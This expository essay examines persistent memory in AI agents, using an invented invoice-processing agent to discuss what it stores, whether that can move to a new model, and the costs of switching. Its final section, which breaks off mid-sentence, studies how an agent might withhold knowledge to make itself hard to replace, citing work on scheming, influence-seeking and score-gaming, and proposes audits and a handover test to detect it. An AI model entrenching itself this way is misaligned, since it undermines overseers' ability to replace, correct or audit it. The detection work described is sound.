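# Persistent memory in AI agents and whether an organization can move what its agents have learned

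## What a deployed agent accumulates and what it means to transfer it

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it work on a task over many steps, such as opening files, calling other programs, and writing to people. Many agents now have persistent memory, meaning records they keep after a working session ends and read again later. Over months of use, these records can accumulate information that nobody in the organization has written down elsewhere. This matters when the organization wants to switch to a newer model or a different vendor. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that shutting down an agent may lose valuable context it has built up, and that current models of computing offer no principled way to preserve or transfer that context.

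Take an invented manufacturer that put an agent in charge of its supplier invoices a year ago. The agent opens the invoices that arrive by email, matches them to purchase orders, picks a ledger account, drafts the entry and hands doubtful cases to staff. Products of this kind are on sale. Microsoft offers a Payables Agent whose account suggestions improve with past invoices and accounting decisions, so a company with a short transaction history gets fewer of them. The payments company Tipalti advertises an agent that applies staff corrections to later invoices, according to an announcement that appeared as PYMNTS's *Tipalti Advances Agentic AI with New AP Agent*. After twelve months the manufacturer's agent holds roughly the following:

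- raw history: every email, every call to another program and every exchange with staff, in order;
- notes on suppliers, for instance that Harlow Castings bills freight on a separate invoice;
- learned exceptions, for instance that a Harlow invoice may exceed the purchase order by up to 3% if the difference is an alloy surcharge;
- staff preferences, such as the controller's wish to get all queries in one message at the end of the day;
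- unfinished tasks, among them a disputed credit note on which Harlow still owes a reply;
- permissions: the agent may draft any entry and approve payments up to 500 euros.

The exceptions are narrower than ordinary company policy. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system for improving agents through human feedback, in which software proposes a rule and tries it on a sample of cases. If the rule catches cases it should leave alone, the software adds conditions on the vendor's name, the range of amounts or the category of service. The rules in a purchasing manual are broader. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), a small test of purchasing agents, the rules cover approval thresholds, supplier restrictions and the procedure for exceptions. The manufacturer could probably reconstruct rules of that sort from its own documents, but it is much less clear that anyone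 could reconstruct the 3% for Harlow.

Unlike the other items on the list, permissions are mostly stored outside memory, so a line in the notes about a 500-euro limit does not grant the permission it describes. Microsoft's agent acts as a user of the accounting software, with access only to the parts it needs. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering post about its hosted agent service, describes a design that keeps login credentials in a separate vault that neither the harness nor the code the model writes can reach.

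### Model, harness and memory store

The model takes in text and produces text. On its own it has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Everything else in the agent is the harness, in the broad sense: tools, memory, permissions, instructions and the code that runs them. (Hugging Face also records a narrower usage, in which "harness" covers only the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests, and "scaffolding" covers the instructions and tool descriptions.) The memory store is the part of the harness where the agent keeps records for later sessions.

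When an invoice from Harlow arrives, the harness starts a session with an empty context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The harness adds the standing instructions and a list of the available stores. The model requests the Harlow file, the harness adds its text to the context, and the model drafts an entry. A clerk corrects the ledger account. The model then writes a line about the correction into the file, and the session ends. If it had not written that line, the next session would start without the lesson. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a similar arrangement, in which a store is a collection of text documents that the agent reads and edits with ordinary file tools.

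The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change over the year. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) argue that it is impractical to train knowledge specific to one project or organization into the weights separately for each user or customer. So nearly everything the invoice agent has learned is stored outside the model and reaches it as text in the context, which is the main reason to expect that much of it can be moved. But the weights supply general background, such as what a credit note is and how freight charges usually work. A model's notes may leave out whatever that model can fill in from this background, and a different model might fill it in differently.

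"Outside the weights" doesn't specify where an agent's data is stored. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works with service providers on tools for moving people's data between them, examined where personal data sits in an agent in *The shifting locus of AI portability* (September 2026). It lists several places within the harness: memory, including preferences and interaction history; the workspace, with its files and system settings; and the guardrails, meaning policies and permissions that limit action. It also mentions a possible further layer of personal "context" that a user could keep separate from both the model and the harness. It concludes that the location is unclear. Chat histories are manageable because people know where they are and can design a clean format for them, but the data that customize an agent are richer and harder to locate.

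The Initiative has individuals in mind, but the manufacturer has the same problem. The controller's wish for one message a day could be stored as a line in a memory file, a sentence that someone added to the agent's instructions in March, or a scheduled job in the workspace. An export of "memory" would include only the first.

### Forms of storage, and the models that write and read them

Agents store most of what they keep outside the model in four forms. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compares these forms under the same change of model. Changes to the model's weights are a fifth form of storage.

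- Raw history is the full, unedited record of conversations and events. It preserves the most, but a model that relies on it has to process the whole record at every reading.
- Retrieved passages are chunks of the raw history that software indexes in advance and fetches a few at a time to suit a query. The original wording survives, though the search may miss the chunk that matters.
- Notes are summaries of the history that a model writes in ordinary language. They are compact and people can read them, but the model decides what to leave out.
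- A fixed-schema graph holds entries of subject, relation and value, such as "Harlow Castings, payment terms, 45 days", under a structure that someone set in advance. Every model fills in the same slots, and a fact for which there is no slot stays out.
- Changes to weights store knowledge in the model's own parameters, through further training on the organization's cases. Consulting such memory adds no cost at run time, as *MemDefrag* (2026) notes, but there is no separate record to open or copy.

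The research surveys make the same basic distinction between memory outside a model's parameters and memory inside them, which *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls nonparametric and parametric. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) adds latent memory, the model's internal working states. The form of these states is specific to the model that computed them, so they are poorly suited to transfer.

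One agent may well use several of these forms at once. Jayaram and colleagues, for example, keep short summaries in a searchable index, each with a pointer to the full original. They also sort records by content into episodes (what happened in a session), facts, and procedural memory (stored methods for doing a task). The dispute with Harlow is an episode, Harlow's payment terms are a fact, and the way to split a combined invoice is procedural memory.

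Goyal and Ray call the model that turns experience into memory the writer, and the model that later uses that memory the reader. As long as the manufacturer stays with one model, that model is both. After the switch, the new model becomes the reader of everything the old model wrote to the store.

If the agent searches its memory by meaning, an embedding model fills a third role. It turns each stored passage and each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the software returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The reader receives only the text of those passages, so a company can change the reader without changing the index. If the company changes the embedding model, it has to recompute every stored embedding, because embeddings from different models can't be compared.

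### Four meanings of "transferred"

Calling an agent's memory portable can mean that the bytes can be copied, that a new model can read them, that the new agent performs as well as the old one, or that the organization can inspect and govern the result. The invoice agent could meet any one of these standards and fail the next, so a vendor who calls its memory portable and an engineer who calls it impossible to move may both be right.

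Copying is usually easy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, and copying the Harlow file would take seconds. But the copy may be incomplete, because Anthropic's service keeps the log of past sessions separate from the memory store, and past versions of a memory may disappear after 30 days unless the customer exports them. If the manufacturer had instead paid for extra training of a model that only the vendor can run, it might have nothing to copy.

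Suppose everything arrives, including the index, but the new system uses a different embedding model. Goyal and Ray tested this case with two versions of one embedding model, both of which produce lists of 1,024 numbers. A database will accept a mixture of the two, and the service keeps running without errors, but the search gets worse. The clerk asks about alloy surcharges and gets back a freight dispute from May. The new model could read the right passage if it received it, and recomputing the embeddings would solve the problem, provided that someone kept the text alongside the numbers. *MIGRO* (2026), which proposes a memory system meant to outlast any one model, separates retrieval from a further step, delivery. Models differ in vocabulary and in how they split text into units, so a system that delivers stored units instead of plain text has to convert them for each new model.

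A new model that reads every file and answers correctly about Harlow's surcharges can still do the job worse than the old one. One cause is evidence that was not transferred. Suppose the tolerance for Harlow was 2% until June and has been 3% since, and the notes give only the current figure. The old agent could look up the earlier figure in its session log, which the export did not include. However capable the new model is, it cannot work out from the notes whether a March invoice was within the limit, because the notes would be the same if the earlier tolerance had been 1%. *MIGRO* proves the general point. Let R₁ and R₂ be two possible histories and F the procedure that turns a history into stored memory. If F(R₁) = F(R₂), but some question has different answers under R₁ and R₂, then no reader with only the question and the stored memory can be sure of answering correctly in both cases.

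Accuracy can also fall when all the evidence is still in place. Jayaram and colleagues describe a one-line preference that stops surfacing because a week of verbose activity records crowds it out of the search results. A new harness that puts the invoice agent's logs and notes into one index could hide the controller's preference in the same way. Some instructions remain after the reason for them is gone. Anthropic's engineers built resets into a harness because one Claude model tended to finish tasks early as its context filled up. The next model they tried did not do this, so the resets were useless. A note telling the invoice agent to split every long invoice into batches could be a similar workaround that is no longer needed. How much accuracy is lost has to be measured, and in Goyal and Ray's test, inherited notes made one model worse and the other better.

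Judging whether an agent performs as well after a transfer also requires a standard of comparison. Jayaram and colleagues propose that two states of memory are equivalent when they lead to the same behavior. That is sensible for moving the same model to a new host but doubtful for an upgrade, since the manufacturer presumably wants the new agent to stop making the old one's mistakes. Goyal and Ray instead compare the new model using inherited memory with the same model using memory it wrote itself, which keeps the model's general ability out of the comparison.

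Finally, suppose the new agent clears invoices as accurately as the old one did, and an auditor asks why Harlow's invoices go through above the purchase order and who allowed it. Anthropic's store creates a version for every change and attributes an agent's changes to its session. These versions belong to the store rather than to the individual memory, so a copy of the current files lacks them. The new agent applies the 3% exception correctly, but nobody can show where it came from. If the exception had gone into the weights, staff could not even find an entry to correct or delete. Conversely, a fully documented set of files may be of little use to the model that has to work from them.

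The manufacturer can therefore test the claim "cannot be transferred" at each level on its own agent. It can export the store and the logs and check them against the originals. It can ask the new model questions whose answers are in the records, including questions about values that have since changed, and then run a month of old invoices through the new agent and compare the entries. For the last level, the controller can try to trace the alloy exception to its source, delete it, and see whether the agent stops applying it. The 500-euro approval limit should fail the first test, because the new agent should get its own credentials.

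## How an organization's knowledge comes to sit in one agent, and how to find it

Suppose that Ines, a clerk at the invented manufacturer, agreed the Harlow exception by phone with Harlow's sales office two years before the company had an agent. She put it in her spreadsheet of odd cases and told the colleague at the next desk, so the company could have lost any one copy without harm. A year after the agent arrived, the only up-to-date copy is in the agent's memory store, though nobody decided to keep it only there.

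### How the store becomes the only copy

*Organizational Memory* (1991), by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, gives the standard account of where a company keeps what it knows. It lists five places inside the organization: individuals, culture, "transformations" (the procedures that turn inputs into outputs), structures (the roles people hold), and the physical layout of the workplace. It also lists external archives, such as former employees and government records. An agent doesn't fit this list neatly because it learns exceptions case by case, as an individual does, but keeps them as records that other software can open. The same piece of knowledge can be in several of these places at once, so a company can lose most copies of it before anything goes wrong.

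The agent first encounters the exception when it flags a Harlow invoice for exceeding the purchase order. Ines tells it that an alloy surcharge is fine up to 2%, and it makes a note, which adds another copy of what she knows. TechRadar's *Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the healthcare AI company Autonomize AI, gives similar cases from hospitals and insurers, such as a nurse clarifying how a policy applies or an operations leader changing how cases are escalated. He worries that such corrections will disappear into a provider's platform. At this stage they haven't, because the nurse and Ines still know what they said.

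Then the staff stop keeping their own records, for a reason the psychologist Daniel Wegner described in *Transactive Memory* (1987). Couples and teams divide up the work of remembering, so each member knows some things directly and knows whom to ask about the rest. Ines's colleagues never learned Harlow's terms because they could ask Ines. Once the agent clears Harlow's invoices without help, they stop asking her, and she stops updating a spreadsheet that nobody opens, since writing down an exception takes her five minutes and no longer saves anyone time.

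Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner tested something close to this in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). Participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save their typing later recalled fewer statements than those who believed it would be erased. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement had gone into better than they remembered the statement. A large replication project failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper, and remembering trivia in a laboratory is very different from working in a purchasing department. Still, one would similarly expect clerks who trust the agent to keep track to remember less themselves.

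In June, Harlow emails the invoices address to say that the surcharge can now reach 3%. The agent mentions the change in the end-of-day message, the controller approves it along with eleven other items, and the agent updates its note. Ines never hears about it, so her spreadsheet is now wrong, which is arguably worse than having none. From then on, the agent can record new exceptions without anyone on the staff really learning them.

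Meanwhile, people forget what they have learned, and some leave. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied wartime American shipyards in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They estimated that, without new output, only about 3% of the know-how gained from production would have remained after a year. Peter Thompson re-examined the same ships in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and estimated a far slower loss, so the 3% is best read as an extreme estimate. Argote's team also could not trace the loss to workers leaving.

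Later work found that the damage from turnover depends on how much of the job follows set procedures. In *Organizational Learning and Forgetting* (2006), Rao and Argote replaced members of laboratory groups, and turnover did more harm in groups without fixed roles and procedures. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), by Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman, found a similar pattern across 268 stores of one retail chain, where turnover did less harm in stores that closely followed prescribed processes. The approval thresholds in the manufacturer's purchasing manual would therefore probably survive Ines's retirement, but the Harlow exception might not, because it was never in the manual.

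Last, the remaining traces disappear when the mail system deletes Harlow's June email on schedule and the old versions of the agent's note expire. None of this requires the agent to do anything except its job. Whether an agent could also bring it about is a separate question.

The sequence is inferred from research on people, and there is little direct evidence from companies with agents. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) gives an invented example of a company whose contract with an AI vendor ends on a Friday. On Monday the software team carries on, because its arguments about the code are in a repository the company controls. The policy team still has all its finished documents but can no longer explain why they say what they do, because the reasons were in conversations with the vendor's product. If the example is realistic, companies should expect the sole-copy problem mainly in work that doesn't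 routinely record its reasons. Invoice processing, for instance, leaves entries in a ledger but no explanation of them.

### How far the agent resembles a key employee

Most managers have met the human version of this, the one person who understands the old payroll system. The comparison holds in two respects. The first is that there is a sole copy, and the company may discover this only when it goes missing. The second is bargaining power. An employee in this position can ask for a raise. The agent asks for nothing, but its vendor sets the price, and a vendor who knows that leaving would cost the customer 50,000 euros can raise the price by almost that much before the customer has a reason to go. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world*, a white paper from a company that sells a platform for running agents, makes the same point from the buyer's side: a vendor will price differently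 for a customer who can credibly leave than for one with two years of state it cannot export. (Contracts and cheap introductory deals affect this too.)

Getting the knowledge out can also be hard even when everyone is willing. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) studied 122 transfers of best practices within eight companies. Szulanski found three barriers that mattered more than a lack of motivation to share or learn, the usual explanation for failed transfers: the receiving unit couldn't absorb the practice, nobody quite knew why it worked, or the two units had a difficult relationship. Each has a rough counterpart here. A new model may make poor use of the old notes, a note to split long invoices may not include the reason, and an outgoing vendor has little interest in a smooth departure.

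The agent differs from Ines in how its knowledge is stored. Her employer can't copy her memory. It can interview her before she retires, but she will forget to mention things, and much of what she knows is tacit, meaning that she uses it but hasn't written it down and may not be able to state it. The agent's store is mostly text, so software can copy it in seconds, and anyone with access can search it for every supplier whose tolerance differs from company policy. The company can also put the same 500 questions to the old agent and the new one and compare the answers, which would be too much to ask of a retiring clerk.

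In other ways the agent is worse. Ines will probably still answer questions by phone a month after she retires, but nobody can consult a model that its vendor has withdrawn. Employees also tend to leave one at a time, so the rest can cover and relearn, while an organization loses every agent on a platform on the same day if the contract ends or the vendor fails. Stacklok cites the collapse of the AI company Builder.ai in 2025, after which customers could not reach systems and data they had built their operations around.

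No export contains the division of labor between the agent and the people who work with it. Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond gave memory tasks to dating couples and to pairs of strangers in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991). Left to themselves, the couples remembered more than the strangers. When the experimenters assigned each partner particular topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, apparently because the assignment conflicted with a division they already had. The manufacturer's staff have learned which invoices the old agent handles well and which they should check. A new agent with a perfect copy of the memory may be good at different things, in which case the staff will check the wrong invoices for a while.

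### What it costs to start again

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a month and succeeds on 90% of them. The organization could buy a better agent, but without the old one's memory, the new agent would start at 75% and rise evenly to 95% over six months as it builds up the same knowledge.

Over those six months the new agent averages 85%, five points below the old one, so the company ends up with 300 fewer successes than if it had done nothing. After that it gains 50 a month, which makes up the 300 in another six months, so the company breaks even at month 12.

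Now suppose that half the memory's value transfers. Full memory would raise the new agent by 20 points, from 75% to 95%, so with half that gain the agent starts at 85%. It then averages 90% over the first six months, the same as the old agent, so the company breaks even at month 6.

For other figures, let *o* be the old agent's success rate, *s* the new agent's starting rate, *e* its eventual rate and *T* the number of months it takes to get there. As long as the new agent's average on the way up is no better than *o*, the break-even month is

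*t* = *T*(*e* − *s*) / 2(*e* − *o*).

| Share of the memory's value that transfers | New agent starts at | Overtakes the old agent in month | Largest cumulative shortfall | Breaks even in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 4.5 | 338 cases | 12 |
| A quarter | 80% | 4 | 200 cases | 9 |
| Half | 85% | 3 | 75 cases | 6 |
| Three quarters | 90% | at once | none | at once |

The result is very sensitive to *e* − *o*, the new agent's eventual advantage. If the new agent still starts at 75% but levels off at 92% instead of 95%, the company breaks even after about 25 months. If the agent levels off at 90%, the company never breaks even. So accumulated memory makes switching hardest when the competing products are about equally good, which is also when a customer would most like to switch for a lower price.

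Even twelve months may be too long. Marshall (2026) notes in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that a new best model arrives every few months. A company that switches each time and starts with no memory might spend most of its time rebuilding what its agents had learned. If it kept most of the memory, it could adopt each new model as it arrives.

The example leaves out engineering time. Suppose each failed case takes a clerk half an hour. The 300 cases then take 150 hours, and four weeks of one engineer's time is about 160. If an engineer's hour counts the same as a clerk's, the engineering roughly doubles the hours to be recovered and pushes break-even past month 18. The example also assumes that the company turns off the old agent on the first day. The company could instead let the old agent do the real work for a few months while the new one practices on copies of the same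 cases and receives the same corrections. That would remove most of the shortfall, but the company would have to pay for two subscriptions, and the vendor would have to still offer the old model.

### What companies report about switching

Marshall reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Among that group, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to a configuration change. For 55%, the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

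Since the applications stayed in place, these companies presumably kept whatever memory they had, so the figures describe the work of fitting a new model to an old harness, as in the example above. Any loss of memory would add to that work. Respondents were not asked which parts they had to rework. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to one model and the next model acts differently.

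One of Marshall's cases does concern lost learning. PayPal trained a small model further on its own examples for an agent that helps shoppers, and accuracy improved, but not enough. It later decided to do less of this training. The work takes a specialist team and, as PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, explained, must be repeated for every new model. In the terms of the example, almost none of the knowledge PayPal puts into a model's weights transfers, but PayPal can repeat the training because it has the examples.

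Surveys of executives are less consistent. According to Pipeline, the automation company Zapier surveyed 542 US executives and found that 89% believed they could switch AI vendors within a month. Of those who had tried, 58% said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that IBM's research institute surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026, and that 71% said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. Many executives were probably guessing, although the two results are compatible if they consider a month's work difficult. IBM also found that the overwhelming majority did not fully understand their own AI dependencies. Both companies sell products in this market and benefit from worry about lock-in, but that doesn't easily explain the gap between expectation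 and experience in Zapier's survey, because the 58% were describing their own attempts.

Stacklok's white paper addresses memory more directly. It lists memory and conversations that a customer cannot export faithfully among the things that raise the cost of switching, and it argues that a company doesn't really own a memory store it can export only as a dump of transcripts. The same caution applies, because Stacklok sells a remedy. The paper also gives no figures on how often such exports fail.

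Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer of 6sense, which makes software for sales teams, gives the most specific answer on what is hardest to move. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, she names fine-tuned models, embeddings and the indexes over them, prompts tuned to one model's quirks, and the history of past evaluations. 6sense keeps all of these to a minimum. The first three take a lot of work to redo, but a company can redo them if it still has its training examples, documents and test cases. It has no such source for recreating a sole surviving note about Harlow. Bloomston's list may omit such notes because 6sense stores them elsewhere, or because nobody notices them until they are gone.

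The other practitioners in IT Brew's article mostly describe uncertainty. Kjell Carlsson of Gartner said, "We're just not even sure what we need to migrate." Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer of the drug company Sanofi, avoided contracts that would involve the company's most important data. He had an internal system built instead and wants 80% of Sanofi's IT tickets to go through it within two years, but he is still working out how to prepare for disentangling Sanofi from its outside vendors. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, warns that a new model may respond differently to the same prompt, so a pricing agent might cut a price and sell 10,000 of an item before anyone notices.

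### Taking an inventory

A company can answer Carlsson's question for its own agent with some tedious work. A list of the AI models in use is a poor place to start. The security vendor Snyk analyzed 3,044 corporate environments and found that the average AI footprint was about three times larger than the model inventory once it counted frameworks, connections to other software, databases and datasets (Help Net Security, *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger than your model*, 2026). Nearly half the companies declared no models in their code and used AI through other firms' services.

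It is better to start from the work the agent does and check every place that could hold something it has learned. Stacklok's list of an agent system's parts can serve as a list of those places: the harness, tools, skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs), context documents, memory and state, test suites, and policies with their audit records. One reason to search beyond the memory store is that, according to Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play*, switching costs are moving out of databases and into things like configurations, permissions and agent behavior. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, similarly argues that the deeper dependence is on the state and the execution environment that a provider runs for the customer.

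For each item, the company records four things.

1. **Where it is.** This should be precise enough for a stranger to find it: the file, the account and the company that runs the server. "In the agent" is not an answer.
2. **Who can read it.** The test is whether a named person can open the item without going through the agent. Asking the agent what it knows about Harlow is useful, but the reply contains only what its search happened to find.
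3. **Whether another copy exists.** Someone searches the manuals, mailboxes and shared drives, and asks the staff before they have had a chance to consult the agent. The copy has to agree with the original, so Ines's spreadsheet with its 2% doesn't count. A backup in the same vendor account protects against accidental deletion but not against losing the vendor.
4. **Whether the company could rebuild it, and at what cost.** The entry should name the source for the rebuilding as well as the hours or the money. If the source is a person, it should name the person.

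For the invoice agent, part of the result might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Item | Where it is | Who can read it | Another copy? | Rebuild, and at what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% alloy tolerance for Harlow | Supplier notes in the vendor's memory store | Finance staff, through the vendor's console | Only an outdated one (2%) | Doubtful; Harlow could be asked, but it gains from a generous answer |
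| Controller's wish for one message a day | A sentence in the standing instructions | The IT administrator | The controller | Yes, five minutes |
| Disputed credit note | Session log | The IT administrator, on request to the vendor | Harlow's mailbox | In part, half a day, and from Harlow's side of the story |
| Search index over old invoices | The vendor's database | Nobody, since it consists of numbers | No, but the company has the invoices | Yes, some computing and several days of tests |
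| Account choices trained into a model | The vendor's model | Nobody | Past entries in the ledger | Yes, by training again, several weeks |
| 500-euro approval limit | The accounting software | The controller | The policy manual | Yes, minutes |

People are most likely to misjudge the last column, in both directions. Tech Trenches' *Vendor Lock-In Is Measured in Time, Not Money* gives an estimate from a real case. In April, OpenAI emailed its customers that it would shut down one of its embedding models in October. The blog's author runs search systems on that model for dozens of clients, with millions of embedded documents, and estimated that recomputing everything, rebuilding the indexes and testing the results would take several weeks and a five-figure sum in dollars, although OpenAI charges only two cents to embed a million tokens (the short units of text a model processes). OpenAI withdrew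 the notice as a mistake the same day. The job is an ordinary project with a known price, even though it looks alarming on an inventory, because the author has the documents and the code to process them again. The Harlow tolerance, by contrast, is one line of text and may be impossible to rebuild.

A store that has grown for a year may hold thousands of items, too many for anyone to check by hand. To find those that matter, the company can start with the notes the agent opened most in the past quarter, according to the session logs. It can also run a month of old cases through the current agent with an empty store. The cases that now fail can be traced to the notes they depended on, and the overall drop in performance is an estimate of how much the memory contributes, 20 points in the example. That estimate applies to the current model, and a new one may depend on the memory more or less.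 Neither method will find exceptions that come up once every three years. Someone has to find those by searching the notes for large amounts, legal duties and named people, and reading the results.

The urgent rows are the ones with no other copy and no reliable way to rebuild them. For the Harlow tolerance, the remedy is for someone to enter the 3% in the company's own supplier records, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. This takes ten minutes while Ines is still there to explain what the surcharge was for.

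Someone also has to be responsible for the whole list. Zinner describes a common situation in which engineering keeps its prompts in code repositories, marketing keeps brand guidance in custom assistants, legal analysis is in private chats, and the purchasing department cannot say what would disappear if a contract ended. Each department could fill in its own rows, but only someone who sees every row will notice that two departments each believe the other has the copy. That person should review the list again whenever a vendor announces a retirement date or an employee named in the last column gives notice.

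## Judging whether an agent is making itself hard to replace

The invoice agent became the only holder of the Harlow exception by doing its job. An agent could also aim for that result, and as long as the work goes well the two cases look much the same. Picture two invoice agents. One picks the actions that get invoices processed correctly. The other picks the actions that make the company likelier to keep using it. Both learn Harlow's surcharge rule, because an agent that forgets the rule makes mistakes, and companies drop agents that make mistakes. The controller is pleased with both. A year of good work is therefore almost no evidence about which agent the company has. (To say that an agent "seeks" or "wants" something means here only that it picks actions because they lead there. It need not feel anything.)

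### Where the worry comes from

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, gave the general argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers search through a huge number of possible behaviors and keep whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because a high score is how it gets influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might produce many, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and the system may settle into roughly the right behavior before it is capable of this kind of strategy. Christiano expected that early on, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful and look harmless, as a good invoice agent also would.

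Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the more specific possibility that a model performs well in training as a way of getting power later, which he calls scheming. He put the probability at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation. He also gave reasons for comfort. Scheming requires extra reasoning, which may hurt the model's performance, and it may not help the model get power.

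The second of these reasons looks stronger in an office than in training. If the invoice agent leaves something out of the shared records in March, it doesn't benefit until the contract renewal in January, so its goals would have to extend well past its current session. The vendor can also replace the product's model even if the manufacturer stays with the vendor. The manufacturer's reliance would then protect the product and its memory, but it would protect the model only if the model counted its successors as itself.

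A less ambitious motive would be enough, though. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a "deployment influence seeker", which wants to be the system doing the work and has no further plan. Redwood expects this motive to be harder to spot than a simple desire for high scores. If developers offer a score-seeking model a high score for openly bad behavior, it should accept, even though they will then train the tendency away. A deployment influence seeker should decline, because it would lose its place by accepting.

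Dependence can also grow without any such motive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states by handing over more and more of the work. One of their mechanisms is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop building human skill at it, making the handover more necessary. A purchasing department that trains nobody to succeed Ines, because the agent knows the suppliers, is a small example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The purchasing department's problem doesn't depend on that assumption, because even an agent that never improves can hold the only copy of what the department knows about its suppliers.

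### Three routes to dependence

An agent that deliberately builds reliance keeps knowledge to itself because that makes it expensive to replace. If an agent is doing this, the gaps in the company's own records should be largest for the knowledge that is hardest to rebuild. The gaps should also grow when replacement becomes likely and shrink when the agent expects someone to check.

A vendor can select for agents that are hard to replace without intending to, through its choice of which product version to keep. Suppose it tries two versions of an agent on different customers. One writes exceptions into its own memory store, and the other writes them into the customer's supplier records. Customers with the first version renew more often, partly because leaving would be harder, and the vendor keeps that version without asking why it did better. Training on ratings could have a similar effect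 if users rate "I've taken care of it" higher than an explanation. This example is a guess based on incentives, and there is little public evidence on whether vendors choose memory features this way. Christiano's argument does cover it, since he allows the trial and error to come from engineers adjusting an automated company as well as from training. If selection produced the habit, the agent should keep both trivial and valuable notes in its own store at all the vendor's customers, and news that it will be replaced should make little difference.

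In another variant, the model seeks high scores. In lectures from November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argues that current training methods produce such models and that they increasingly cheat to get those scores. An invoice agent like that would write good handover notes if it expected someone to grade them and careless ones otherwise, whether or not it was about to be replaced.

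Knowledge can accumulate in an agent without any aim or selection, simply because staff stop keeping their own records and the old copies expire. In that case, knowledge should be missing from the shared records wherever writing it there took an extra step, and a plain instruction to record it there should close most of the gap.

An agent can also move from one route to another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns against assuming that a model's motives at the start of deployment will last, since they may change through context that several copies share. A memory store is that kind of context. If one session wrote "finance relies on me for supplier exceptions; keep it that way", every later session that opened the file would read it. Staff can read the file too, which helps the company. A disposition in the model's weights would leave no such line, since each session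 would arrive at the same behavior by itself.

An agent decides very little about where its knowledge is stored. The people who build the harness choose which stores exist, when the agent writes to them and what its instructions ask it to record. Anyone investigating an agent should therefore start with its permissions. If the invoice agent isn't allowed to edit the supplier records, its failure to update them is no evidence of its motives. But an agent can have more control over what it writes. In products such as Anthropic's, the model itself writes and edits the memory files, so it chooses whether the Harlow note reads "allow 3%" or "allow 3% for alloy surcharges, per Harlow's email of June, approved by the controller". As agents work for longer between human checks, more of what the company knows will depend on choices like that one.

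### What the records can show

The table sets out what each route predicts for four things a company can observe.

| What to look at | Deliberate reliance-building | Selection | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new knowledge goes | Shared documents look complete but lack what is hardest to rebuild | Mostly the agent's own store, at every customer | Wherever the harness makes writing easiest |
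| Whether notes cite sources | Citations missing most often from valuable notes | Missing wherever nobody rates or checks them | Missing wherever a citation took an extra step |
| Whether staff learn | Vague answers to questions that would make staff independent | Quick fixes, with explanations only on request | Full explanations on request |
| Handover notes after news of a replacement | Worse, if the agent expects no check | About the same | The same or better |

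Most of these observations are weak evidence on their own. The knowledge that is hardest to rebuild is often also the hardest to put into words, so an honest agent that writes mediocre notes would leave the same gaps as one that withholds knowledge on purpose. The company can correct for this by giving the session logs to a model from another vendor and asking it what belongs in the supplier records. If both models skip the Harlow exception, it is probably hard to notice. But if only the invoice agent skips it, and it repeatedly skips similar items, the gap needs another explanation.

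To test whether the agent will teach people what it has learned, a clerk can ask it how to handle a combined invoice without its help, then try one. The company should also ask the agent to explain something unimportant, such as the format of a weekly report, because only a difference between the two answers is evidence about motive.

A company that finds gaps should first assume accumulation, because that explanation doesn't require anyone to have done anything unusual. The easiest check is to give the agent write access to the supplier records and tell it to enter every new exception there. If the records are complete a month later, the company has solved its practical problem. It still can't be sure about the motive, because an agent that wanted to stay would presumably also obey an instruction that someone was going to check.

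### A handover test

An experiment could separate the motives better than the records do, because software, unlike a clerk, can be in two situations at once. The company copies the agent with its memory and runs the copies through the same month of cases. Among these are, say, 40 new exceptions that appear only in staff corrections. At the end, every copy gets the same request for notes of up to 2,000 words, addressed to a different model that will take over the work. What differs is the reason:

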